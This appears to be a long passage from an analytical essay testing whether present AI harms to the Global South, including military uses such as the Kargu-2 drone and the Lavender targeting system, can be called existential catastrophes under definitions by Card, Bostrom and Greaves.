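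The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust did not natally alienate Jews, because the central traditions of Judaism survived. Card replies that we should also ask whether individual victims could maintain their connection to those traditions. Many had lost their families, their villages and the Yiddish-speaking life that went with them. To keep a way of life, you need other people to live it with as well as memories of it. *Social death and the loss of a 'world'* supports using Card's concept with interviews about the genocides in Darfur and the Nuba Mountains of Sudan, though all the interviewees were living in the United States or Britain.

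Card accepts that social death can be partial, and that people can sometimes recover part of a lost heritage. She also does not think that every group can suffer it. That depends on whether the group lasts and contributes significantly to its members' social identity. A political group formed around one issue, or a temporary or specialised cultural group, may not shape its members' lives enough.

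The Global South does not seem to be a group of this kind. Its 6.9 billion people have no common language, religion or set of traditions to hand down, and many may never have heard the term "Global South". Some peoples within it could suffer social death, but the South could not suffer it as one people. This is another reason to make the group-level claim about a smaller group.

A harm can also be existential for a people without being genocide. Under the Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, but an epidemic or a rising sea can end a people without anyone intending it. (Card thinks wrongdoers can be guilty of an evil even if they did not aim at the harm, provided they could reasonably have foreseen it.) So critics of AI need to show that a people's shared life is in danger, which is much more than showing that its members are poor or badly treated,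 but they don't need to show that a company or an army wanted the people to disappear.

### How officials use the word

Officials often describe threats to states, and sometimes to individuals, as existential. Leaders of small island states have long used the term for sea-level rise, because it could make their countries uninhabitable. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants, roughly one in every 800,000 people alive today. If they all had to leave for good, Tuvalu could cease to exist as a society, even though the rest of the world would carry on.

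In its July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice called climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions". On states that lose their land to the sea, the court said that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when one of its constituent elements disappears. So Tuvalu might keep its legal status, and perhaps its seat at the United Nations, even if its people scattered and their grandchildren grew up speaking only English. In that case, the people could still suffer what Card calls social death.

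Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, applied the word "existential" to individuals in a London speech in November 2023, as governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. She acknowledged that AI might endanger humanity's existence. She then suggested that it is also existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and for a young father's family when biased facial recognition puts him in prison.

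More recently, UN officials have used the word mostly for threats to the whole world. At a press briefing in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). He repeated the warning at the General Assembly six days later (ABC News, *UN chief says power has polarized the world and urges leaders to cooperate*, 2026). Inequality differs from the other two because it is not clear how it could destroy humanity by itself. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist who discussed Guterres's list in *Arab News*, treats inequality as something that makes the other two threats worse.

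Rafizadeh defines existential threats as risks that "could permanently halt humanity's progress". Later in the article, he says that small island states face existential risks from sea-level rise. By his definition, a rise that drowned only those states would not count. He has switched from threats to humanity to threats to particular countries without telling the reader, which is easy to do because both uses of the term are common.

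Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to The New Indian Express' *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026). In the same speech, he asked governments to consider how AI affects employment, democracy and the environment. In the quoted remarks, he calls these effects human rights impacts and uses "existential risk" only for the risk to humanity as a whole. This suggests that someone can take present harms seriously without calling them existential.

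### The difference between 99% and 100%

The best reason to reserve a word for the end of humanity comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper. Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though most people think the latter is bigger.

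With 8.3 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion and leave about 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. Killing everyone would add only those 83 million deaths, about one-hundredth as many as the first 99%. But the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, the number of future lives is:

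(1 billion people × 1 billion years) ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

That is over a million times the number of people alive now. Even if the estimate is far too high, the deaths of the last 1% of humanity would eliminate an enormous future that the deaths of the first 99% would leave possible. Bostrom can therefore accept that genocide is terrible and still put extinction in a separate category.

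Cremer and Kemp mention Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who does not accept the argument. She thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. On her view, the deaths of the last 1% of people would still be dreadful, but the lives that never begin would not add a vast further loss. So how much worse extinction is than the death of 99% of people depends on whether we owe anything to people who might never exist.

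Parfit's reasoning also partly supports the group-level claim. If 9,900 members of a people of 10,000 die, the remaining 100 might keep the language alive and raise children in it. If all 10,000 die, nobody is left to do so. So destroying a whole people is worse than the death toll suggests, and Card makes much the same point when she turns attention away from the number of deaths. The analogy is imperfect because when a people ends, other people can still have children. The loss of the people's future may therefore be small if you care only about the total number of good lives, but not if you also care about particular languages and traditions, which other people's children can't replace.

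### Dilution, and the question "existential for whom?"

Another reason to keep the word narrow is that it can then help people set priorities. Bostrom wants the concept to do this because he thinks altruism is scarce and we shouldn't waste it on projects that merely feel good. An official might have to choose one of three proposals to fund: sea walls for an island state, legal aid for people wrongly jailed because of facial recognition, or research to prevent engineered pandemics. If all three applicants call their problem existential, the word means little more than "very serious" and no longer helps the official choose.

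This is a real drawback, but the narrow meaning on its own is also a poor way to rank risks. It puts a genocide and a mild recession in the same class, since neither is existential. It also leaves out probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is as much an existential risk as a one-in-ten chance. Cremer and Kemp note that the usual definitions set no minimum probability a catastrophe must have before the risk of it counts. An official setting priorities would have to consider scope, severity and probability under either meaning.

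Defenders of the wider use can also avoid most of the confusion by saying who is in danger. The word "fatal" is useful even though a fatal accident may kill one person or five hundred, because we can ask how many died. Similarly, "existential for Tuvalu" and "existential for humanity" clearly refer to different dangers. Bostrom did something close to this in 2002, when he combined "terminal" with "personal", "local" or "global".

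How severe a harm is and whom it threatens are separate questions. Bostrom's examples of a terminal outcome for one person are death, permanent severe brain damage and life imprisonment. A man who loses his health insurance may die as a result, or he may find another plan the next month. A wrongful arrest that ends after a week is a serious injustice but not a terminal outcome. Harris's examples are existential in this sense only in the worst cases.

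Specifying who is threatened also doesn't settle whose claim should come first, which matters when groups are in conflict. In the war in Gaza, for example, people on both sides have said that their own people's survival is at stake. And in practice, people leave out who is threatened. A headline writer may shorten "an existential threat to a people of 10,000" to "an existential threat", and readers will then assume it means a threat to everyone.

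"The Global South" names who is in danger, but it covers so many people that it changes the scope of the claim. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counts a risk as local if it affects "some geographical region or a distinct group", and as global if it affects all of humanity "or a large part thereof". The South has about 83% of the world's people, so a risk to all of it is clearly global, while a risk to a single people within it is usually local. The harm is crushing in every case in the table, and the cases differ only in how many people it reaches and for how long.

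| Who suffers the harm | Share of people alive today | Scope on Bostrom's 2013 scale |
|---|---|---|
| An island people of 10,000 | About 0.0001% | Local |
| A country of 100 million | About 1.2% | Local |
| The whole Global South, for one generation | About 83% | Global |
| The whole Global South now, and humanity in almost all future generations | About 83% now | Pan-generational, and so existential |

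(There are borderline cases. India has about a sixth of the world's population, so it could be both a region and a large part of humanity.)

Even a crushing harm to everyone in the South would not be existential in the standard sense if later generations recovered. It would be in the same category as Bostrom's short-lived global tyranny, which is still one of the worst things that could happen. Singh and Vale would need evidence of crushing harm across most of the South to place present-day AI harms in that category. They would need much less evidence to show crushing harm to a single people. They could call that harm existential for that people, but its scope would be local.

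## What tests must a harm short of extinction pass?

If AI permanently impoverished most people in the Global South, humanity would survive, but many people would put the disaster in the same category as extinction. Whether they would be right depends on whose existence is at stake, how severe the harm is, whether it is permanent, how much of it AI caused, and how strong the evidence is. We need all five tests because a harm can pass four of them and still fail the fifth.

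### Four ways to define an existential catastrophe

Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) compares definitions based on extinction, the value humanity actually loses, the loss of expected value, and the loss of potential.

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction. Greaves points out that only *premature* extinction can count, because the universe will one day be unable to support life and humanity will die out whatever we do. This definition still leaves out some outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a permanent world dictatorship, or climate change that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support. A harm to the Global South that falls short of extinction can count as existential only if the definition includes cases like these.

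The next option is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On this definition, we judge events in hindsight. Suppose you help somebody across the road, and the slight delay changes which people meet and which children they have. A century later, one of the people born as a result sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Your helping somebody across the road would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is arguably a little strange, though not obviously wrong.

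Greaves prefers expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a future has a 50% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected value is 50. Helping somebody across the road doesn't lower the expected value of the future, because beforehand nobody has any reason to think it will make a dictatorship more likely.

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, but Greaves finds that "potential" could mean several things. If it means the best future that is still possible, then almost nothing destroys it. In her example, a world dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, so the best future is still possible, but the dictatorship surely counts as an existential catastrophe. "Potential" might instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best course of action. But then a dictatorship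 might not reduce humanity's potential at all, since the best course of action would be to end it. Greaves concludes that the only good way to understand "potential" is as expected value.

This matters for the Global South because much of the poverty there may be something that rich countries could end but won't. If we measure potential by what humanity would achieve at its best, such poverty doesn't reduce that potential, even if it lasts forever. Greaves's definition accounts for how likely people are to refuse to help. Singh and Vale have good reason to prefer it because they blame Northern companies and governments for their choices.

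### The formula

Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate extinction would remove:

E[V, p] − E[V, pC] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, pX])

V is the value of each possible future, and p is the probability of each future given our evidence. E[V, p] is the expected value of the future as things stand. C is the event in question, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. pC and pX are what the probabilities would be if C or X happened, respectively. The left side of the formula is the expected value we would lose if C happened, and the bracket on the right is the expected value we would lose from extinction.

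Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but says that 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't think there is a correct figure, because the concept is vague. She also suggests requiring that the loss be permanent.

The formula relies on the assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad. If it were only slightly bad, the right side of the formula would be small, and fairly ordinary losses would count as existential catastrophes. Greaves accepts that people disagree about this. Some doubt that we can harm people by never creating them, some care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, and some think that other species would be better off without us. She leaves open what benchmark these people should use.

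If a harm is already under way and we know about it, the formula gives a loss of zero, because p already reflects the harm and supposing that it happens changes nothing. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". One solution is to use the probabilities from before the harm began. To judge the effect of a factory closure in 2024, for example, we would ask what the town could have expected in 2023.

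The same problem applies to poverty that people already expected to continue. If most people in a country were going to stay poor with or without AI, their poverty may be a terrible injustice, but AI has not reduced the expected value of their future.

### A worked example

Suppose that some event permanently costs 85% of humanity 60% of their welfare, and leaves the other 15% unaffected. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that:

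- everyone's welfare was equal before the event;
- the size of the population stays constant, as does the affected share;
- a future in which humanity is extinct has a value of zero.

If the whole future was worth 100 before the event, the affected people's share was 85. They lose 60% of that, which is 51. Extinction would have removed all 100, so the event removes 51% as much. It is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%.

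At α = 50%, the event barely qualifies, with a loss of 51% if 85% of humanity lives in developing economies. With UNCTAD's figure of 83%, the loss is 49.8% and the event no longer qualifies. The difference between 49.8% and 51% is not important, so it is best to treat α as a rough guide.

If α is 90%, a harm confined to 85% of humanity cannot qualify on these assumptions unless it makes their lives worse than not existing, because even if they lost all their welfare, the loss would be only 85%. Anyone who thinks that permanently ruining the lives of 85% of people should count as an existential catastrophe therefore has a reason to choose a lower α.

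Even with the lower α, the harm has to reach more than half of humanity. India has about a sixth of the world's people, so a disaster that permanently removed all the welfare of everyone in India would cost about 17%. This is why the tests have to include whose existence is at stake. (A harm that is existential for one people meets a different standard.)

The assumption of equal welfare also matters a lot, because the same percentage loss removes a smaller share of total welfare if the victims start out poorer than everyone else. Suppose the unaffected 15% start with twice as much welfare each. They now have 30 units and everyone else has 85, for a total of 115. The affected people still lose 51, but this is only 44% of the total, so the event no longer qualifies at α = 50%.

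Defenders of the wider use should object to this, and they can, because the formula does not include a method for calculating V. Someone who believes in prioritizing the worst off could count each unit of their welfare double, which brings the loss back to 51%. V could also include things other than welfare, such as justice or the survival of a culture, though it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

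### How long the harm lasts

Now suppose that the same people lose the same 60% of their welfare, but they recover after 100 years. If humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years at its present size, the loss is:

51% × (100 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.0051%

A century of misery for about seven billion people comes to about one ten-thousandth of the loss needed at α = 50%. The percentage is tiny because the formula compares the harm with everything that could happen in a million years. With a shorter future, it is much larger:

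| How long humanity would otherwise last | Loss from 100 years of harm |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 years | 0.0051% |
| 10,000 years | 0.51% |
| 1,000 years | 5.1% |
| 200 years | 25.5% |
| 100 years | 51% |

The harm qualifies at α = 50% only if humanity would otherwise have lasted less than 102 years. Few people think our future is certain to be that short, but some moral views have a similar effect. If you care only about people alive now, the future that matters lasts about one lifetime, and a century of harm covers all of it. On that view, a present disaster can come much closer to being as bad as extinction.

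People who think extinction is likely should also assume a shorter future. A 10% chance of extinction every century gives humanity about 1,000 years on average, so a century of harm would remove around 5% of the total. Those most pessimistic about superintelligence should therefore count present harms as a larger share of the total than optimists do.

Bostrom's scale of scope combines how many people a harm affects with how long it lasts, so permanence needs its own test. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) proposes separating the two and defining an existential risk as a catastrophe that is global, affects all later generations, and is terminal in intensity.

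Torres also suggests that "permanent" may be too strict. It would be strange to exclude a disaster that crippled civilisation for a billion years just because people then recovered. The formula handles this quite well. In the worked example, a harm that lasted for 990,000 of the million years would be a 50.5% loss, which is still enough at α = 50%.

But the formula can also go wrong without a separate test of permanence. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, after which the world returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss could be as great as from extinction, even though humanity's later prospects are unchanged. Greaves says we may want to exclude this case because none of the dangers people worry about in practice are like it. We could do so by requiring that, at every later date, a large part of the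 future's value from that date on is still lost.

Evidence that millions of people are suffering now does not show that the harm is permanent, as this standard requires. The Global South is a political category less than a century old, and over a million years the descendants of people in the Global South and North would presumably move and have children together. For 85% of humanity to stay poor for all that time, something would have to make most people poor in each new generation.

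### Could mass misery be a flawed realisation?

Singh and Vale try to fit their argument into Bostrom's scheme. They suggest that if humanity avoided a hostile superintelligence, or even built a utopian one, "at the expense of ecological collapse and widespread misery in vulnerable populations", this should probably count as a flawed realisation. Bostrom's term requires that humanity reach technological maturity in a way that is both dismally and irremediably flawed.

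If humanity avoided a hostile superintelligence by never building one, and never developed much further, the outcome might be permanent stagnation. It would not be a flawed realisation, because humanity would not have reached technological maturity. The version with a utopian superintelligence fits the definition better, since a society that had one would probably be close to the limits of what technology can do.

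Widespread misery might destroy enough value to make the outcome dismal. But if the vulnerable populations were a tenth of humanity and everyone else flourished, most of the value would remain. Singh and Vale don't say how many people they have in mind.

"Irremediably" is the hardest condition to meet. A society with a utopian superintelligence would presumably have the means to feed people, clean up rivers and treat disease. If people were still miserable, it would probably be because those in power refused to help them. A later government, or the same government after a revolt, might decide otherwise. To call the misery irremediable, we would need a reason to think no government would ever do so.

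Nobody can bring back the dead or an extinct species, so Singh and Vale could reply that many of the losses are already irremediable. But every fatal car crash is irremediable in this sense. Bostrom's condition concerns whether anyone could correct the flaw in humanity's future, and people can often build a good future after losses they can never reverse.

Ecological collapse is their best candidate for a flaw that nobody could fix. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) opens with an essay by Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström, who lead the Earth Commission, a group of scientists. They say that humanity has crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", which are limits on processes such as climate change and freshwater use, and that some parts of the Earth system are close to irreversible change. According to another chapter, coral reefs have already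 passed their tipping point and may functionally collapse within a decade.

But Denton and Rockström also think the Earth is still resilient, and they describe a path to recovery. Humanity would exceed the boundaries for a time, halve its emissions every decade until 2050, restore damaged ecosystems, and return to safer conditions by mid-century and beyond. This would be very hard, and it might not bring back every reef. Still, if they are right, the damage so far is not irremediable as a whole. They blame the damage on consumption, unequal use of resources and short-term economic incentives, so even if it were irremediable, we would still have to ask how much of it AI had caused.

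Singh and Vale's argument would work if AI gave a small group permanent control of the world and that group left everyone else in misery. Greaves counts a similar case, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling, as an existential catastrophe. But such a takeover would be a future event, and call-centre redundancies and electronic waste are not examples of it. At most, present harms might contribute to existential risk by making such a takeover more likely.

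### How much of the harm did AI cause?

Attribution needs its own test because people often use AI where things are already going badly. Armies are more likely to use AI-guided drones in countries at war, so you would be right to expect many deaths in a country where such drones are flying. But the war might have killed most of those people without the drones.

Greaves gives a more extreme example. A dictatorship takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows that the rule is permanent. Everyone else hopes to overthrow the regime. When the public discovers the truth years later, people's expectations for the future collapse. But the discovery does not make the future any worse, since the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over.

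Two ways of working out pC, the probabilities if an event C happens, give different answers here. Conditioning means working out what you should believe once you learn that C has happened. By that method, the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe, because learning of it would make you much more pessimistic. Counterfactual imaging means working out what C would bring about if it happened, while holding the past fixed. By that method, which Greaves prefers, only the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

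We should assess harms from AI the same way, by comparing the actual world with what it would have been without AI, including whatever people would have used instead. Without AI, an army might have sent ordinary drones, and a company might have moved its call centre to a cheaper country. If a third of the loss in the worked example would have happened anyway, AI's share is 34%, which is not enough at α = 50%.

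This comparison can understate AI's role in a harm. Suppose a mine that has poisoned a river supplies both AI companies and carmakers, and either group alone would buy enough metal to keep it open. The mine would still have poisoned the river without AI, so AI seems to have made no difference. The same is true of cars, so the comparison would imply that neither industry is responsible. In cases like this, it makes more sense to divide the responsibility between them.

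Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, a paper on the worst outcomes of climate change, use a looser standard. They define a global catastrophic *threat* as "a plausible and significant contributor" to global catastrophic risk, though they admit that "plausible" and "significant" are ambiguous. By this standard, AI need not be the main cause of a disaster to be a threat. That suits the contributory claim but is too weak for Singh and Vale's stronger claim that AI's harms are themselves as large as an existential catastrophe.

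### How strong must the evidence be?

The probabilities in Greaves's formula are meant to be the ones the evidence supports, which can differ from what people believe. She points out that a bad day is not an existential catastrophe just because it makes you much more pessimistic about humanity.

The worked example requires very strong evidence that the loss is permanent. Suppose that 85% of humanity has already lost 60% of its welfare, but we don't know whether the loss will last for a hundred years or for the whole million years. If there is a 10% chance that it is permanent, the expected loss is about 5.1%. For the expected loss to reach 50%, we would have to be about 98% sure that the loss is permanent.

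A much lower probability is enough for an existential *risk*. In the same example, if α is 50%, a 10% chance that the harm is permanent is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. That would be an extraordinarily large risk, and nobody should wait until they are 98% sure before acting on it. So Singh and Vale would need less evidence to say that present harms carry an existential risk than to say that those harms are already an existential catastrophe. They would still need some reason to think the harm could be permanent.

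Climate researchers have had a similar disagreement about how much weight to give worst cases. Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected extreme warming, and that uncertainty is a reason for precaution. They cite an estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide would most likely warm the planet by 3°C, but has an 18% chance of warming it by more than 4.5°C. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agree that catastrophic scenarios deserve study, but say that exaggerating their likelihood is also risky and that scientific and public discussion already overemphasizes them.

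Both sides can be partly right, because it takes less evidence to justify studying a possible disaster than to claim that it is happening. Singh and Vale make a claim about the present, so we can check much of it against records of deaths, wages and pollution, which can establish how severe the harm is. Judging whether the harm is permanent would be easier if we knew how people have fared after similar harms, and whether something about AI would make recovery harder this time.

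### The lower bar of global catastrophe

A harm that does not qualify as an existential catastrophe might still be a global catastrophe. The best-known threshold comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. According to the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom led, a disaster that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would count as a global catastrophe, even if it left some region unscathed. One that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not. Bostrom and Ćirković chose not to set an exact cut-off between these figures. Later writers have sometimes treated the upper figures as the threshold, as Baum (2009) does in a review of the book.

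*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, sets a much higher threshold. Its definition, as quoted by Gizmodo, requires the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population "or a comparable impact". Kemp and colleagues call a 10% loss of population "global decimation" and require a 25% loss for a global catastrophe. Both terms also require severe disruption to critical systems such as food. Kemp and colleagues chose 10% because humanity has suffered a loss of that size before and 25% because it has not, and they say the figures are partly arbitrary.

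| Source | What counts as a global catastrophe | Deaths required today |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of loss is enough | At most 10 million (0.12% of humanity) |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Deaths of about 10% of humanity, or a comparable impact | About 830 million |
| Kemp and colleagues | Loss of 25% of humanity, with severe disruption to critical systems | About 2.1 billion |

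The highest of these figures is about 200 times the lowest, so the choice of definition can determine whether a harm qualifies. The 1918 influenza pandemic meets Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but not the other two. According to a 2016 HuffPost article, the Black Death may have killed nearly one in six people alive at the time, which would meet the 10% threshold but not the 25% one.

Some definitions set no numerical threshold. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* defines a global risk as one that could harm a "significant proportion" of the world's output, population or natural resources. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on catastrophic risks, has used the term "global catastrophic risks" for risks that could worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory. Its examples range from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards to extinction. Under that definition,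 AI could cause a global catastrophe without killing anyone if it stopped poor countries from getting richer and the effects lasted long enough.

The definitions that allow for economic loss or "comparable impact" suit harms to the Global South better than those that count only deaths, because much of the harm that Singh and Vale describe is not fatal. The broader definitions require a judgement about how much lost income or ill health is as bad as a death, but some cases are clear. If 85% of humanity lost 60% of their welfare for a century, that would surely be comparable to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. It would be a global catastrophe, although it would remove only about 0.005% of the value of a million-year future.

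### The five tests together

On the assumptions of the worked example, we can estimate AI's part in a loss by multiplying four numbers:

share of humanity affected × share of their welfare lost × share of the future affected × AI's share of the harm

If any of these numbers is very small, the result is very small too, however large the others are. The evidence test is then to judge how confident we can be in each number.

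| Test | Question | Standard for an existential catastrophe at α = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whose existence is at stake | How many people does the harm reach? | More than half of humanity, unless it makes lives worse than not existing |
| Severity | How much of their welfare do they lose? | About 59% or more, if the harm reaches 85% of humanity |
| Permanence | Could they ever recover? | The loss lasts for all, or nearly all, of humanity's future |
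| Attribution | How much would have happened without AI? | AI's own share of the loss is still above 50% of what extinction would remove |
| Strength of evidence | How do we know? | Records of the harm so far, and a good reason to expect it to be permanent |

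## How much harm has military AI done in the Global South?

Singh and Vale put military harm first, and it is the harm that most obviously kills people. They say the North operates most "(partially) lethal autonomous weapons systems", while the South suffers most of the harm from them. But the main casualty study they cite is about drones with human pilots.

### Drones, autonomous weapons and targeting software

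A remotely piloted drone has a human crew who watch its video feed, choose the target and decide whether to fire. An autonomous weapon doesn't need anyone to make those choices. After somebody activates it, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained in an August 2021 statement that the user doesn't choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the attack (reproduced in Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Targeting software only sorts intelligence and proposes people or places to strike, and officers decide which proposals to approve.

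Autonomy and AI are also different things, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. On a loose enough definition, even a land mine is an autonomous weapon. The Harpy, a weapon Israel developed in the 1980s, circles over an area for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects. It picks its own targets, but it only has to recognise a radar signal to do so.

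Singh and Vale say that scholars have documented civilian deaths from partially autonomous weapons since at least 2012, and they infer that such deaths have probably risen since. Their source for that date, *The Civilian Impact of Drones*, from Columbia Law School and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, is about American drones flown by remote pilots. The word "partially" makes their claim somewhat easier to defend, because a piloted drone may use AI to stay on course or to sort its video. But if a person found the target, watched it and fired, we need further evidence before we blame AI for the deaths.

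The ICRC's statement describes autonomous weapons in 2021, the year Singh and Vale were writing, very differently. It said that armies mostly used them against certain types of military objects, for limited periods, in places without civilians and under close human supervision. If so, autonomous weapons had probably killed few civilians by then, however many deaths piloted drones had caused. Apart from piloted drones, Singh and Vale's only specific case is an autonomous attack in Libya.

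### Did the Kargu-2 attack people on its own?

In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord broke out of Tripoli, which the warlord Khalifa Haftar's forces had besieged. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. According to the panel, the drones were unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

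The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can steer it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The panel wrote "or", so its report doesn't establish which aircraft made the attacks. "Programmed to attack" describes what the weapon could do, and the panel doesn't say that anybody used it in autonomous mode or that it killed anyone. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) was right to say that the incident would be the first of its kind "if confirmed".

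Some press coverage made the evidence sound stronger than it was. James Vincent of The Verge wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the attacks. In the panel's full paragraph, the things that suffered casualties are most naturally Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which the previous sentence is about. (Vincent did point out that the panel never says outright that autonomous robots killed people.)

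Experts disagreed about how to read the panel's report. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the weapons used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, said that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but that we don't know whether it did. He added that the same battle involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon. Kallenborn explained that confirmation is difficult because a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

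It is also unclear what autonomy would have added. The government's forces already had piloted drones, precision rockets and new howitzers, and the panel says advanced technology from Turkey was a decisive element in Haftar's defeat. An autonomous weapon can keep attacking when jamming cuts its radio link, but the government's side did the effective jamming in this battle, so this advantage may have been small.

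Libya doesn't fit well with Singh and Vale's claim that the North engineers these weapons and tests them on the South, either. A Turkish state-owned company made the Kargu-2, UNCTAD counts Turkey as a developing economy, and the people who used the weapon were fighting a Libyan civil war.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, set out both sides of the debate over whether civilians would be better off if autonomous weapons became common. Defenders of these weapons say they should be compared with the humans who would otherwise decide, whose conduct in war is "not always a very high standard". The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots so that they would obey the laws of war. If such robots did spare more civilians, armies might even have a duty to use them.

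The main objection is that a machine may misidentify its target. A Harpy homes in on radar, and Kallenborn points out that a child walking down the street won't be carrying a powerful radar. But a weapon that relies on image recognition might mistake the child for a soldier. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that such weapons might also fail to tell a fighting soldier from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. Nobody knows whether the weapon in Libya chose any targets, so that case doesn't settle the disagreement.

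### Lavender and the war in Gaza

The evidence about targeting software is much more detailed. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the software. Outlets such as Fortune (2024) repeated their account without verifying it.

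According to the officers, the process worked roughly like this:

1. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how much they resembled known militants.
2. The army chose a cut-off, and everybody above it became a potential target. A lower cut-off made the list longer.
3. An officer approved each target. One officer said that he spent about "20 seconds" on each, mainly to check that the target was male, and that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" (the quotations appear in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024)).
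4. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when the target went home, often to his family.
5. The army bombed the house.

A third system, Habsora, proposed buildings rather than people as targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory".

The officers said a sample check had found Lavender to be right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. That figure excludes the relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people Lavender had identified correctly. +972 reported that in the early weeks the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

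The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its software only helps analysts gather and analyse intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. But Nover noted in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The disagreement is mostly about whether analysts identified operatives with help from a database or approved identifications the software had already made. Outsiders can't settle that without the army's records.

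#### How much did the software add?

*The Human-Machine Team* suggests what the Israeli military wanted from such software. According to +972, the book's pseudonymous author was the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He wanted a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets (reprinted in Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*). At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

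A longer list doesn't kill anyone unless the army acts on it, and the number of civilians who die depends on the rules for each strike. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham blamed the deaths of whole families on the targeting systems in combination with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy. An invented example shows why it is hard to split the blame between them. Suppose that software makes the target list four times as long, and looser rules allow four times as many civilian deaths per strike:

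| | Strict rules (2 civilian deaths per strike) | Loose rules (8 per strike) |
|---|---|---|
| Short list (1,000 strikes) | 2,000 deaths | 8,000 deaths |
| Long list (4,000 strikes) | 8,000 deaths | 32,000 deaths |

If the army has both the software and the loose rules, 32,000 civilians die. Removing the software alone would save 24,000 of them, and so would tightening the rules alone. Each therefore seems to account for three-quarters of the deaths, although the two shares add up to more than 100%. So it could be true both that AI made an enormous difference and that commanders could have prevented most of the deaths just by tightening the rules.

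This example assumes that an army without the software would have stopped at 1,000 strikes. It might instead have bombed whole neighbourhoods without a list of names. In that case, Lavender would have affected who died more than how many people died.

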